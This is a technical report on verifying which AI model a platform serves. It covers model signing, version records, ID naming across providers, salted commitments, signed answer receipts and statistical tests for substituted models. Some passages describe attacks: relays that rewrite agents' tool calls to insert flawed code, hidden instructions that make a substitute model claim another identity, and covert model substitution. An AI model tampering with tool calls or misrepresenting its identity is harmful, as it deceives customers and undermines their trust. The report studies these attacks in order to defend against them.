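Developers can use the log to discover misuse of their names. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who signs an unauthorised model as the company. The signature is valid, but it appears in the log, where the company can find it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for its signing tool, therefore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

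The log also makes it harder to single out a victim. Without it, an attacker who controlled a developer's signing account could send one platform a special version and everyone else the normal one. With it, the special version would need its own log entry, but somebody would still have to notice that entry. Google, which helped to build the library, therefore overstates the protection when it writes that the log makes such attacks impossible. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs, and that an attacker who takes over an identity provider may obtain unauthorised certificates.

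A public log suits open models better than closed ones. Each entry shows that a particular developer signed something at a particular time, which could give away an unannounced release, though it doesn't reveal the model's weights. The signing tool also works with a private Sigstore installation. A developer and a platform could share one, but outsiders couldn't inspect the log.

### Who signs models and who checks them?

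NVIDIA is the clearest example of signing in regular use. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. It signs each version just before publication, and customers can check the signature with open-source software.

One of the signed models in NVIDIA's illustrations is Meta's Llama 3.1, but customers check it with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check therefore shows that NVIDIA published those files, not that Meta signed them. Customers who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download the certificate from NGC, which supplies the model too. A platform should save the certificate separately, so that somebody who breaks into NGC can't replace both the model and the certificate.

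IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore under a named IBM address, but IBM's *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental. Google and Kaggle have tested signing models automatically at upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Kaggle has integrated the format but elsewhere calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so it is safer not to count Kaggle as a full adopter.

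Hugging Face offers an older method in which publishers sign their commits with their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 showing that fewer than 2% of models on the platform used it.

Signature checking is further behind than signing. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces software that stops a program from starting if its model fails the signature check, but describes it as alpha, an early test version. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that platforms still had to enforce signatures manually when downloading models.

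| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Signing every published version | Documented practice at NVIDIA for its own NGC models; experimental at IBM |
| Signing automatically at upload | Prototype at Kaggle |
| Loading a model by an address that contains its hash | Available in KServe for models packaged as container images |
| Refusing to start a server after a failed check | Alpha software from Sigstore; proposal for KServe |
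| Hashing weights in a graphics processor's memory | Research software |
| Append-only version records, checks at intervals, signed links to parent versions | Recommendation |

Container images, a standard way of packaging server software, also save time in KServe. Kliukovkin, who wrote one of KServe's features for loading them, found that a server that already held a 140 GB image could start using it in 11.7 seconds, while downloading loose files again took about 41 minutes. The image took about twice as long as loose files to download the first time, but a busy platform still has a commercial reason to use images, which also make exact versions easier to request.

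Amazon Bedrock's signed hardware measurements, described earlier, are a more advanced safeguard than most in the table, but AWS doesn't describe comparing them with a manifest from the developer.

### Converted and fine-tuned copies

A platform often serves a changed copy of the model it received. It may quantise the weights, convert them to another format, or fine-tune the model for a customer. Each of these changes the files, so the copy needs its own manifest and version record. CoSAI recommends a new signature after any such change.

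The new record should contain the manifest hash of the parent version, and whoever made the copy should sign the record. Suppose a platform receives version A, quantises it to make B, and fine-tunes B to make C. C's record points to B, and B's record points to A. If the developer later finds a backdoor in A, the platform can use these records to find B and C, even if their names and hashes are all different.

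The signed link identifies who made the copy, but that person could still have changed more than the record shows. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at whether an outsider could check a quantised copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models, and none recorded everything needed to do this reliably. At most 148 had the original weights and calibration data available, and none recorded how the publisher had built the conversion software.

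This gap doesn't mean that the files are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. With only the information on the model's page, they succeeded with one. They succeeded with seven, on a computer with an ordinary x86 processor, after they supplied two missing details:

- The publisher had stored some parts of the model at a different precision from the one its usual label implied.
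- The conversion software can round a multiplication and the addition after it in one step or two, depending on how the publisher compiled it. The tiny difference can change the stored weights.

A compiler setting that forces the two-step rounding made all four tested file types identical on two kinds of computer. In a test on one model, the setting had no measurable effect on quality. It is an easy improvement for any platform that converts models.

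Some types of quantisation also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same model and text but got slightly different numbers. Using their version changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished model. A platform therefore has to keep and hash the calibration file itself, not just record how it made the file.

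Platforms can check conversions more easily than outsiders can because they control their own conversion software. In tests of 16 configurations, the same program on the same machine produced identical output on all ten runs. A platform can keep the program, its settings and the input files, then repeat the conversion years later if somebody questions the result. Matching output shows that the platform converted the model honestly, but it doesn't protect against the quantisation attack described earlier, which works through conversions done honestly.

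Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, so the record has to rely more on the signer's claims. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the platform loads alongside an unchanged base model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and the connection between them. Otherwise a server could load a genuine base model with a genuine adapter that was not meant for it.

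### Keeping records after a model retires

A platform should keep version records long after it stops serving a model. In 2028, a customer may find a strange error in a report written in 2026 and ask which model produced it. Researchers may find a backdoor in a retired version while models fine-tuned from it are still running. If the platform has deleted the retired version's record, it can't trace those models.

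Even a manifest with thousands of lines is tiny compared with the weights, so storage cost isn't a good reason to delete the records. The weights are expensive to keep, and a platform may have to delete them under its contract with the developer. The record is still useful after that, because if a copy of the weights turns up elsewhere, the platform can compare its hash with the recorded one to check whether it is the same version.

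The platform also needs to keep the signature file and everything needed to check it. A Sigstore certificate expires within minutes, but the log's timestamp shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid, so users can verify the model at any later time, as Sigstore explains. With ordinary certificates, the platform should save the full certificate chain and a dated record of its own signature check, because the issuer may no longer exist when a dispute arises.

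### Hashing in the graphics processor

Checking files on disk does not verify the weights that reach the graphics processor (GPU) running the model. Some systems copy weights straight from storage into GPU memory, bypassing the main processor, so ordinary hashing software never handles the data. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents software that hashes the weights after they reach the GPU.

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at once. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, much as Rekor does with its log entries. It can also produce a separate hash for each layer, which helps an auditor confirm that fine-tuning changed only the layers it was supposed to change.

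Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with standard hashing on the main processor:

| Hash function and GPU | Speed relative to the main processor |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 on an RTX A6000 | 1.1 to 30 times as fast |
| SHA-256 on an A100 | Up to 52 times as fast |
| SHA3 on an RTX A6000 | Up to 269 times as fast |

The 269-fold result is less relevant to most platforms than the SHA-256 results. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, so standard hashing is already fast and using a GPU speeds it up less. The comparison also used software that hashes a model as one long sequence. The library that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested hashed 30 GB in about a second on a large server by processing many pieces at once, and Sentry's speed advantage over that library would be much smaller.

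The largest model in the tests was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 GB. Current models can be more than a hundred times larger and run across many GPUs. Sentry's method should work for them, since each GPU could hash its own share of the model, but the published tests don't cover this. The software works only on NVIDIA's chips.

Sentry's hash won't match the file hashes in an ordinary manifest either, because Sentry hashes the numbers in memory, without the file's header, and combines them differently. A platform would have to load a verified copy once, record its Sentry hash, and compare the hash of each later load with the recorded one. The platform would need a separate reference hash for each way of splitting or quantising the model during loading.

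### What a matching hash can't show

A matching hash shows that two sets of files are the same, but a model poisoned before release will pass every hash check. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives users no information about what a model does or how the developer made it. If a platform recorded a doctored model's hash without checking a signature, later checks will confirm only that the doctored model hasn't changed.

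A recorded hash also doesn't show what a server is running. Someone could alter the files after the check but before the server reads them. In Kliukovkin's proposed design, the check runs when a group of programs first starts. If the model server alone crashes and restarts, it reads the same files again without a new check. Making the files read-only for the server reduces this risk, and checking the hash in GPU memory would reduce it further.

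Those measures work against outsiders and accidents, but not against an operator who controls the machine, because the operator can run one model and report the hash of another. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs Sentry is honest. A customer who doubts the platform can't make that assumption, so even perfect version records won't prove to them which model is running.

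## How can a version's identity be passed from developer to platform to customer?

A platform may know which version of a model it runs, but its customers see only the model ID. The developer may not know which version is running either, since it has no access to the servers on a service like Amazon Bedrock. To solve both problems, the developer and platform can exchange signed records about each version, and whoever serves the customer can attach signed evidence of the version to each response.

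### An exchange of signed records

Direct integration is a technical and contractual link between developer and platform, with no other party between them. The two companies can use it to exchange records as well as model files. Like the hashing routine it builds on, the following exchange is a recommendation:

1. The developer sends its signed manifest with the model ID and a list of the changes it permits, such as storing the weights at 8 bits.
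2. The platform checks the files and returns a signed receipt. This gives the manifest hash, the platform's own ID for the model, and the regions and start times of each deployment. If the platform converted the model, the receipt also gives the hash of the converted copy.
3. The developer compares the receipt with its own records and raises any discrepancy before customers get access.
4. For an update, the developer sends a new manifest that names the version it replaces, and the platform returns a new receipt.
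5. To withdraw a version, the developer sends a signed notice with a reason and a deadline. The platform replies with the time at which the last server stopped using it.

If AWS forgot to update Bedrock in one Region, Anthropic would notice that Region's receipt was missing and could ask why. AWS could still send a false receipt, but the receipt would have AWS's signature on it.

Each message also needs a serial number and an expiry date, so that nobody can resend last year's manifest, whose signature is still valid.

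The exchange becomes less reliable if a distributor collects models from developers and passes them to platforms. The platform can still check the files against the developer's signature, but the distributor could hold back a withdrawal notice, and the platform would keep serving a model that the developer had withdrawn. The platform would notice a gap in the serial numbers only when the next message arrived. The developer might also never learn which platforms had the model, because the receipts would go to the distributor.

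Hosts of open weights may have no link to the developer and have to discover changes such as Moonshot's template repairs for themselves.

If a relay at the customer's end substitutes another model, the customer would be misled even if the developer's and platform's records were all correct.

### One version under several names

Customers can buy the same version of Claude from several companies, which don't all write its name the same way. Anthropic publishes the formats for its own API, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Applied to an older and a newer model, they give these IDs:

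| Where the customer buys | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | claude-opus-5 |
| Amazon Bedrock | anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 | anthropic.claude-opus-5 |
| Google Cloud | claude-sonnet-4-5@20250929 | claude-opus-5 |

The long number in the older IDs is the date of the snapshot, a fixed version of the model. Starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic stopped including dates in its IDs. Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, uses the same IDs as Anthropic's API, according to AWS's *Available models*.

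Software can't safely translate these names by a simple rule. The Bedrock ID for Claude Opus 4.6 ends in "-v1", but the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation, doesn't. A program that only added "anthropic." to the front would get Opus 4.6 wrong. The request would probably fail rather than reach the wrong model, but a lookup table from the developer would prevent the error.

Some Bedrock IDs also have a prefix that controls where AWS may process the request. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists IDs that begin with "us.", "eu.", "au.", "in." and "global.". A customer whose logs contain both "eu.anthropic.claude-opus-5" and "global.anthropic.claude-opus-5" has used one model under two location rules. Customers who use Claude Fable 5.2 through the bedrock-runtime endpoint must use a prefixed ID.

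Microsoft's Foundry service lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "claude-sonnet-4-5", with no date. On Anthropic's own API, the same name is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, so the version it refers to can change. The name probably refers to the same version on both services, but a customer can't confirm that from the name.

Even the matching dates in the table show only that the companies use the same label. Anthropic could publish a signed list pairing each platform's ID with the manifest hash, and the platforms' receipts would support the list.

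A version can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 9, 2027 as the earliest date the model could reach end of life on Bedrock, while Google Cloud gives June 8. A one-day difference hardly matters for a planned retirement, but if Anthropic found a backdoor in the model, it would need every platform to stop serving it at once. The withdrawal notice would then have to list every ID under which customers could reach the model.

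### Which names stay fixed?

A pinned ID always refers to the same version. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing model ID, and a new version gets a new ID. All the current IDs in Anthropic's *Models overview*, such as "claude-fable-5-2", contain no date and are therefore pinned.

Anthropic says that people commonly confuse pinned IDs with aliases. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a pinned ID, but the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias. Anthropic can still change the software around a pinned model, so "configuration" in its promise must mean something narrower than the whole serving stack. On Bedrock, the promise also depends on AWS having installed the right files.

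OpenAI is less clear about its current names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots let customers lock in a version, then lists "gpt-6-astra" as the only name under "snapshots and aliases". A customer can't tell from this whether the name will always refer to the same version.

An OpenAI research manager, Ted Sanders, was much firmer in June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes his comment about a cheaper version of the o3 model, which said that its weights were unchanged, that OpenAI never silently changed models in the API, and that a changed model would get a new name. The one exception was "chatgpt-4o-latest", whose name at least suggests that the model behind it changes. However, an employee's comment from last year is weaker evidence than a promise in the current documentation. OpenAI still has some names that openly refer to a changing model, and its *Changelog* records an update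 to one of them, "chat-latest", on August 6.

Google says its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", which leaves it more room to change them than Anthropic's wording does. It moves aliases such as "gemini-flash-latest" to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. The new release may be stable, a preview or experimental, and Google says experimental models are typically unsuitable for production. A business that uses this alias and misses the email could therefore be switched to an experimental model without knowing it.

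Microsoft lets customers choose how to upgrade each deployment, which is their own installation of a model in Foundry. They can upgrade automatically when Microsoft adopts a new default version, upgrade automatically only when Microsoft retires the current version, or opt out of automatic upgrades. Under the first two settings, the deployment works like an alias, because the customer's software keeps calling it while the version behind it changes. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes the default version of an OpenAI model, and customers can look up the current version at any time.

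If a customer opts out of automatic upgrades, the deployment returns errors once the version retires. This is the best setting for a customer who needs to know exactly which version answered, because an error is much easier to notice than a new model. However, someone has to plan the replacement before the version retires. These rules apply to Microsoft's Standard deployments, and the available settings vary by model and provider.

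### Should a platform publish its hashes?

Customers cannot check promises about model names. A platform could publish the manifest hash beside each model ID. It should do this for open weights, because anyone can compare the hash with the developer's public files. For closed weights, there are good reasons to keep the hash private.

Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a hash, but outsiders can use one to test a guess about which model a product uses. Matching hashes could reveal that a company's cheap and expensive assistants run the same model with different instructions, or identify the model behind a start-up's product when the start-up has agreed not to disclose it. Companies in these positions would not want to publish their hashes, even though customers might be glad to have the information.

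A published hash could also let an outsider confirm a leak. Someone who is offered stolen weights could hash the files and compare the result with the published value before paying. The buyer could instead run the model and compare its answers with those of the official service, but that takes expensive hardware and gives a less certain result.

Publishing the whole manifest would reveal more than publishing only its hash. The file sizes would indicate roughly how many parameters the model has. Someone could also guess the contents of a short configuration file, hash the guess, and check it against the file's hash in the manifest. A platform that wants to disclose something without revealing these details should publish only the manifest's hash.

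If a platform published its hashes, customers could see when a version changed and whether two platforms claimed to run the same one. A false hash would also be a more specific misstatement than a vague product name, so it would be easier to hold the platform to account. If the platform keeps its hashes private, customers have only its word for which version they are using.

Customers of a closed model can't check the hash of its files against the files themselves or the running server, so publishing the hash protects them less than it appears to, and most of the disadvantages fall on the developer. For closed models, it makes more sense to publish a value that only an auditor can connect to the hash.

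### Commitments that only an auditor can open

A salted commitment is such a value. The platform generates a long random number, called a salt, and computes:

C = H(salt || digest)

Here the digest is the manifest hash, the two bars mean joining the values end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The platform publishes C and keeps the salt secret.

Two products that run the same model have identical digests, but different salts give them unrelated values of C, so outsiders can't tell from C that the model is the same. Someone with a stolen copy of the model can compute the digest but can't compute C without the salt. A 256-bit salt has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

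When an auditor asks, the platform hands over the salt, the digest and the developer's signed manifest. The auditor recomputes the commitment C from the salt and digest, compares it with the published value, and checks the digest against the manifest. A platform that committed to version A in March can't persuade an auditor in June that it committed to version B, because it would have to find a different salt and digest that gave the same C.

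The platform should use one salt for as long as a product stays on the same version. Customers can then save C with their answers and treat any change in C as a change of version. If the platform chose a new salt every week, C would change every week, and customers couldn't use it to tell whether the version had changed.

The platform also needs to back up the salt, because the commitment can't be opened without it. The auditor needs to be bound by confidentiality, because anyone who knows the salt and digest can check leaked copies against the digest. The auditor still has to examine deployment logs or other evidence of which version the servers ran, because an opened commitment shows only which version the platform claimed to run.

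### A receipt for every answer

A customer can't tell from a commitment to a version what happened to a particular request. The platform might have used a fallback model or cut off the end of a long document. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes that AI services produce a "route receipt", a short record of how they handled each request.

The receipt can include the model the customer requested and the one that answered, any fallback, the service tier (such as priority or standard), the tools used, and whether the service shortened the input. A required field lists redactions. If the platform hides a detail, it has to mark and explain the omission, so that the customer doesn't mistake a hidden fallback for no fallback.

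Schmalbach illustrates the idea with a fictional company, Northstar, that summarises contracts. Its staff test the model alias "contract-pro-latest" and are satisfied, but a later summary misses an important exception. The receipt shows that there was no fallback or change of tier, but that the alias pointed to a version from April 18, while the staff had tested one from March 2. They can run the same contract through the March version to see whether the update caused the error.

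Schmalbach suggests showing ordinary users short labels such as "fallback used", giving developers and administrators enough detail to investigate a fault, and giving auditors the fullest record. A salted commitment would fit this arrangement. The customer's copy of the receipt could contain C, and the auditor's copy could contain the salt and digest.

Schmalbach surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs as of April 29, 2026. All had some of the necessary pieces, but none offered a portable record of the full route for each answer. For example, Bedrock reported the service tier and the model chosen by its prompt router, while OpenRouter returned the name of the model that answered after a fallback. Schmalbach didn't test the services, so their actual behavior may differ from the documentation.

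Route receipts would mainly help with honest mistakes. The proposed fields don't include a signature, so a dishonest relay could write a false receipt or edit a true one. The field naming the model that actually answered is also optional, although it matters most for integrity.

### How AEX ties an answer to a request

*AEX* proposes that a service add an attestation, a signed statement about the request and answer, to its response. The rest of the response keeps its usual format.

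The customer's software asks for an attestation in its request and can include a nonce, a random value that it uses once. The service then:

1. hashes the request together with the nonce, which gives the request commitment;
2. hashes the complete response, apart from the attestation, which gives the output commitment;
3. signs a statement containing both values and attaches it to the response.

The customer's software recomputes the hashes of the question it sent and the answer it received. If a relay altered either one, the corresponding hash would not match.

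Two programs can write the same data with different spacing or in a different order, so AEX converts it to a standard form before hashing. Relays may also add harmless fields, such as a tracking number, so the customer can choose whether the request commitment covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, the commitment also records which of the chosen fields were absent, so that a relay can't add one unnoticed.

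Many services stream long answers in chunks. If the service hashed and signed each chunk on its own, a relay could delete one or change the order without breaking any signature. AEX prevents this with a chain of hashes. Leaving out some fixed labels that separate different kinds of hash, the calculation is:

- chain₀ = H(r || e)
- chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ || H(i || chunkᵢ))

Here r is the request commitment, and e is the commitment to the request after any permitted changes, so e equals r if there were none. Each step combines the previous result with the hash of the next chunk and its position, i. The last result is the output commitment, which the service signs in the attestation on the final chunk.

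Suppose an answer arrives in three chunks, "Do", "not" and "restart the server". If a relay removes the second chunk, the customer's software calculates a different final value and rejects the answer. Swapping two chunks also changes the value. Because the chain starts from the request, a relay can't attach a genuine answer to a different question. If the relay cuts the answer short, the final attestation never arrives.

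A service can also sign checkpoints partway through a streamed answer. If the connection fails, the customer's software can then distinguish an answer that was verified up to a checkpoint from one that was never verified. Without checkpoints, the software can't verify any of the answer until it ends, so an agent should wait for the final signature before acting on a streamed instruction.

### Permitted changes

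A company might run a gateway that adds the company's instructions to employees' questions. Under AEX, the gateway signs a receipt containing the commitments for the request as it was before and after the change. If a second gateway changes the request again, its receipt must start with the commitment that ended the first receipt. The last receipt must end with the commitment for the request that the service carried out.

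Changes to answers work in much the same way. The provider signs its original answer, and each company that changes it signs a before-and-after receipt. Suppose a gateway removes card numbers from answers. The customer's software can verify that the provider produced an original and that the gateway changed it, but it can't see the original, so it can't tell whether the gateway removed a card number or reversed the advice.

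The receipts identify who made each change, so a customer with several intermediaries could find the one that caused a problem, as long as they all took part. AEX doesn't allow checkpoints for a rewritten answer, because a signature on the start of the original doesn't cover the new text.

The customer also has to decide whose signatures to accept. Each signer publishes its keys at a standard web address, but anyone can do this, including a relay that rewrites answers and signs them itself. The customer's software should also reject answers without an attestation, because otherwise a relay could avoid the check by removing the attestation.

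AEX's request commitments can leak information too. Suppose a hospital's requests are identical except for the diagnosis. Without a nonce, someone who obtained a commitment could hash the standard request with each possible diagnosis until one matched. A nonce prevents outsiders from precomputing these hashes or noticing that two commitments came from the same request. But AEX returns the nonce in the attestation, so anyone who obtains the whole attestation can still test guesses. The salt in a version commitment gives better protection because it is secret.

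The evidence that AEX works comes from a prototype with two proxies and a simulated provider on one computer. The prototype passed all 60 automated tests, and all 100 timed runs produced a valid result. Checking an attestation took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of exchange. This delay is negligible, but a simulation can't show whether programs from different companies would calculate the same hashes over a real network.

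### Signing only what an agent executes

AEX relies on honest relays to sign for their changes. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme, sign-c, that reduces this reliance by signing only the tool calls that an agent runs, the part of an answer that can do the most immediate damage.

A gateway on the provider's side signs the reason the model stopped and the ordered list of tool calls, including their names, IDs and arguments. The signature also covers a hash of the request and the session and turn numbers, so a relay can't reuse an old call. A small program on the customer's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. It also signs outgoing requests so the gateway can detect changes to them.

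The checking program is set up in advance with a list of which routes should have signatures and which key each one uses. If a relay removes a signature, the program rejects the answer. The relay can still withhold everything, but the customer will notice that. This protection works only if the customer gets the key through a channel that the relay doesn't control. A reseller that also supplied the customer's software could include its own key in it.

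Luo and colleagues used 439 pairs of original and altered answers to decide what to sign. When the signature covered less than the tool calls, it missed attacks. When it covered the surrounding text, the program rejected every reformatted answer, including harmless ones. A signature on the raw data failed whenever a relay changed the order of two fields.

They then tested sign-c on new-api, an open-source relay. In one attack, the relay replaced good code in a tool call with code that had a security flaw but still passed the software's public tests. The researchers replayed 353 such changes to solutions for programming exercises and 58 to bug fixes for Django, a web framework. Sign-c blocked all 411. The best content filter caught 30% of the changes to exercise solutions and 9% of those to Django fixes, because the replacement code looked ordinary.

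Sign-c also accepted all 694 unaltered answers in a separate test. If those answers were statistically independent, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would be noticeable with an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day. The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, while the model took almost 18 seconds.

Blocking an attack doesn't give the agent the instruction it should have received. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, the scheme reduced the attack's success rate from 74.6% to zero. However, the agent completed only 80.9% of its ordinary tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% without one. Rejected calls may account for the difference.

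These results cover changes to spacing and field order on a single relay, but not relays that reassemble streams or convert between providers' formats, which can change the data more. The researchers also ran the signing gateway themselves, whereas in practice each provider would have to set one up.

| | Route receipt | AEX | sign-c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Model, fallback, tools and other facts about the route | Request, or chosen parts of it, and the whole answer | Tool calls, stop reason and a link to the request |
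| Signed by | Nobody, in the proposed fields | Any signer the customer trusts | A gateway on the provider's side |
| Harmless changes by a relay | No check | Spacing and field order pass; others need a signed receipt | Spacing and field order pass; changes to the text are ignored |
| Tested on | Comparison of documentation | Simulated provider | Real models through one relay |

A provider could offer both AEX and sign-c. AEX is the better choice when a person will read the answer, because sign-c would let a relay change medical or legal advice without detection. For coding agents, sign-c looks easier to introduce, since it works even if the relay's operator doesn't cooperate or know about it.

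### False claims with valid signatures

A platform could secretly use a smaller model and still put a valid signature on every answer. The AEX proposal acknowledges that an attestation doesn't show which weights ran, whether the platform added hidden instructions, or whether the answer is true. Sign-c has the same limit, because it links a tool call to the provider's key but lets the provider choose the model.

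An honest platform could also sign a false statement by accident. In 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A signing program that copied the model's name from the request would have signed those answers without detecting the error. A safer program would take the version's identity from the server that loaded the weights, after that server had passed its hash check.

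Signatures are still useful against a dishonest platform, because the customer can keep them as evidence. Suppose each signed answer includes the salted commitment for its version. Two years later, an auditor opens the commitment and compares it with the deployment logs, which list a smaller model for that day. The platform can't blame a relay for changing the label, because its own signature covers the label and the answer together.

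## Can a customer tell from the answers alone which model is running?

Few customers receive signed answers, so most can check only the text. Statistical tests on that text can usually detect an endpoint that answers every request with a model clearly different from the advertised one. The tests are much less reliable when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model or handles only a small share of requests, and they can't prove what caused a difference.

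### Comparing two sets of answers

Even an honest host's answers vary, so an auditor collects many answers from the suspect endpoint and many from a reference endpoint, usually the developer's own API. The auditor then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities.

Let P be the reference's distribution of answers to a prompt and Q the suspect's. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that Q = P for every prompt. If the suspect sends a share ρ of its requests to a substitute whose distribution is S, then:

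Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρS, so Q − P = ρ(S − P)

If a provider uses a substitute model for a tenth of its answers, the distribution of answers shifts only a tenth as far as it would if the provider replaced them all. Out of 200 answers, about 20 come from the substitute, and the auditor doesn't know which.

A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest endpoint, and its power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one. Auditors normally fix the false-alarm rate first, often at 5%, because a test could otherwise achieve perfect power by flagging every endpoint. A power figure applies only to a particular substitute model, value of ρ and number of requests.

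### Questions that give a model away

Customers can't identify a model by asking its name. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. With a suitable hidden instruction, every substitute model claimed to be the advertised one.

Fingerprint questions are more useful because different models tend to answer them differently. One tool, LLMmap, sends eight fixed questions and compares the answers with a library of known models to find the closest match. The audit of shadow APIs showed that the closest match can be the wrong model.

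Models also favour certain options when asked to choose at random, and these biases differ between models. When Tian asked one of Google's Gemma models for a random digit in a fresh conversation, it chose 3 in 94% of cases. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from five simple random choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour. The auditor sends 250 requests in total and compares how often each option comes up at the two endpoints.

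Each question gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the endpoints were the same. The test combines the five p-values in a way that emphasises the smallest, so a clear difference on one question still counts if the other four show none. Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models when the substitute answered every request. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they analysed. However, with some models, changing only the settings triggered an alarm.

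### Comparing ordinary text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test that works on longer answers. In their main experiments, the auditor used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each endpoint. The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token or character. It then averages these counts over many pairs and calculates:

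MMD = (average within the reference) + (average within the suspect) − 2 × (average between them)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two reference answers match in 12 places on average, and so do two suspect answers. If a reference answer and a suspect answer also match in 12 places on average, the MMD is 0. If they match in 9, the MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles many times and recalculate the MMD each time. The test flags the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more.

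In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that ran at lower precision or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their text. It always detected a complete change of model, except between some members of Meta's Llama family, where it detected the change about 75% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024. They ran each test ten times at a 1% false-alarm level and failed an endpoint only if at least half the runs rejected it. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed all of theirs. (Liang co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.) Each audit cost a dollar or less.

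These results established that an outsider could find differences cheaply and with a known error rate. They don't show that anyone cheated, and they are too old to guide a choice of host today.

Model Equality Testing is weak when only some of the answers come from a substitute model. The test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is a squared distance here, so it shrinks with the square of the substitute's share of the answers. If a tenth of the answers come from the substitute, the MMD is a hundredth of what it would be under full substitution.

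The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect, but the auditor must also run a genuine copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe the procedure:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the suspect, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the genuine copy.
3. Score every answer by how high its tokens stood in the genuine model's ranking of possible next tokens.
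4. Find where the suspect's score falls among the 100 genuine scores for that prompt, as a number between 0 and 1.
5. Check whether the 100 positions are evenly spread.

If the suspect service runs the same model, each of its answers is equally likely to rank anywhere among the genuine ones. When most of its answers rank above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, they are consistently less typical than they should be.

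Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every substitution share from 0 to 100%. The average ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three small models. It was only 0.05 against 8-bit versions of two of them, Gemma and Mistral. This equals the test's false-alarm level, so the test was no better than chance at detecting those versions.

The researchers also found that a harmless formatting difference can make a service fail Model Equality Testing. The test rejected Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

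### Why Cai and colleagues turned to hardware

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reached a much harsher conclusion about such tests. It evaluated the main detection methods, including text classifiers, questions about the model's identity, benchmark scores and Model Equality Testing, against providers that covertly served a smaller or quantised model and tried to avoid being caught.

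They also examined log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely the model was to produce each token. These carry more information than the text alone, because two models may produce the same word but assign it different probabilities.

Cai and colleagues judged software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Tests of the output text needed many queries and still missed subtle substitutions. Methods that used log probabilities failed because the rounding differences described earlier change those numbers even when the server runs the advertised model.

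Two different sets of weights can behave almost identically, and better statistics can't remove that problem. One proposed solution is to run models inside trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that can produce signed evidence of what they have loaded. In the proposal's own evaluation, this slowed the model only modestly.

Their conclusion still holds for small changes such as 8-bit quantisation, but it is too pessimistic about complete substitution, which even the 2024 test usually caught. A customer can also run a text test without the provider's cooperation, which hardware evidence requires. In 2026, researchers made text tests better at tolerating legitimate differences and detecting partial substitution, both of which Cai and colleagues had found difficult.

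### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Most models can correctly state the boiling point of water, and none can reliably state the most obscure chemical facts. Some questions between these extremes can help identify a model because it gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong, and other models often give a different one.

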